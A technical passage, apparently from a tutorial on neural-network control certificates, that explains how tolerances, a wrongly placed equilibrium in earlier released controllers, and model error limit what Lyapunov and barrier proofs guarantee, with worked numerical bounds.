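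A numerical tolerance can also weaken the result. The tutorial's discrete-time example asks the verifier to prove

V(x_{t+1}) − 0.9·V(x_t) < 10⁻⁶.

The theorem has zero on the right-hand side, but Li and colleagues add the tolerance to deal with the equilibrium, so V may stop falling once it reaches about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The proof shows that a trajectory that stays in the box approaches a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but not that it converges to the equilibrium.

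If h is a ReLU network, its gradient jumps at the kinks, so the proof has to cover the whole Clarke Jacobian there instead of a single gradient.

### An equilibrium that is not one

A proof of convergence to x* also assumes that the system stays at x* once it gets there, which means f(x*) = 0. A verifier that excludes a neighbourhood of x* never tests this. Suppose an engineer believes that the system

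ẋ = −x + 0.1

has its equilibrium at 0 and proposes V = x² with κ = 1. The condition V̇ ≤ −V becomes −2x² + 0.2x ≤ −x², which holds for every x ≤ 0 and every x ≥ 0.2. If the verifier excludes the states with V < 0.04, the proof succeeds. Yet every trajectory converges to 0.1, inside the excluded neighbourhood, and none converges to 0.

Li and colleagues say that two earlier continuous-time methods contain this mistake. One is Neural Lyapunov Control (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019). Its released code uses a controller without bias terms, so the control input at the origin is always zero. That is correct for the inverted pendulum but wrong for path tracking, where a vehicle exactly on the circular path would drive straight ahead and leave it. In the equations that Li and colleagues give, the input needed to stay on the path is the vehicle's length parameter divided by the path's radius.

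The other method is an actor-critic method that Wang and Fazlyab published in 2024. Li and colleagues tested the trained controllers released with it and found that none had the correct input at the equilibrium. For the double integrator (ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u), the controller's input at the origin was 0.3733 instead of 0, so the system accelerates away from the state to which it supposedly converges. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the input should also have been 0 but was −0.0633.

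The developers of a competing method reported these findings and cite them as a reason for comparing their own results only with discrete-time methods. But the claims are specific, and anyone with the released files can check them. An open issue in Neural Lyapunov Control's public repository also describes the path-tracking error, which is in the code for one system and doesn't affect the method's theorem or its pendulum example.

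If a proof excludes a level set around the supposed equilibrium and the boundary condition holds, it still shows that trajectories enter that set and stay there, though not that they converge to x*. Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantees vacuous, which is too strong for proofs of this kind. In the one-dimensional example, the proof correctly shows that trajectories end up within 0.2 of the origin.

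The mistake is easy to prevent. Li and colleagues write their controller as

u(x) = c·tanh(N_c(x) − N_c(x*) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c)),

where N_c is a neural network, c is the input limit and u* is the input that holds the system at x*. At x* the two network terms cancel and the formula gives exactly u*, whatever the weights are. The designer still has to calculate u* correctly.

### How much model error a proof tolerates

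A real machine never follows the equations in the computation graph exactly. Suppose that its true motion is

ẋ = f(x) + e,

where the error e may vary with the state and with time. The true margin is then q + ∇h·e, which is at least q − |∇h·e|. The derivative condition therefore still holds for the machine if |∇h·e| is no larger than q.

The verifier already has everything it needs to check this. On each box it has computed a lower bound on q and a range for each entry of the gradient. If Gᵢ is the largest absolute value in the range of entry i, and the error in ẋᵢ is at most ēᵢ, the proof survives on that box as long as

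G₁ē₁ + … + Gₙēₙ ≤ the lower bound on q.

In a mechanical system, many of these terms are zero. The rate of change of a position is a velocity by definition, so that equation has no error, and only the acceleration equations contribute.

The running example has one state variable, so the tolerable error on a box is the bound on q divided by the bound on the size of N′. The boxes on the negative side give the same values as these:

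| Method | Box | q is at least | Size of N′ is at most | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 0.5] | 0.224 | 0.606 | 0.37 |
| Interval arithmetic | [0.5, 1] | 0.208 | 0.929 | 0.22 |
| Linear relaxation | [0, 0.5] | 0.367 | 0.606 | 0.61 |
| Linear relaxation | [0.5, 1] | 0.670 | 0.929 | 0.72 |

The box with the smallest margin limits how much model error the proof can tolerate. The four-box proof by interval arithmetic therefore also covers every system whose rate of change differs from −x by at most 0.22. The tighter bounds on the same boxes raise this to 0.61. The true limit is 0.96, because the model moves inwards at a speed of 0.96 at the edge of the safe set, x ≈ 0.96, and any stronger outward push would carry the state out of the set. Tighter bounds therefore increase the proven robustness even when a looser proof has already succeeded.

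A large margin alone is weak evidence of robustness. Doubling h doubles both q and the gradient, so the tolerable error stays the same.

A Lyapunov condition tolerates less model error closer to the equilibrium. For ẋ = −x with V = x² and κ = 1, the margin is x² and the gradient has size 2|x|, so the tolerable error is |x|/2. If the model may be wrong by up to 0.1, the condition is guaranteed only for |x| ≥ 0.2. The verifier had to exclude the same neighbourhood, |x| < 0.2, for ẋ = −x + 0.1, because a wrong control input at the equilibrium has the same effect as a model error. An engineer can therefore use the size of the excluded set to work out how accurate the model has to be.

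The tutorial gives a discrete-time counterpart. It assumes that a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step and that V otherwise shrinks by a fraction κ. Trajectories that start with V ≤ ρ then keep V ≤ ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ and the next state always lies in the box.

The limit on e has to come from outside the verifier. As with the Lipschitz constant of a black box, physical limits, such as the range of loads a vehicle may carry and the strongest wind in which it may fly, are a safer basis than samples. The limit must also include effects that the equations omit, such as a motor that responds with a delay. A digital controller needs a further argument, because it holds its input constant between updates, while the derivative condition assumes that the input follows the state at every instant.
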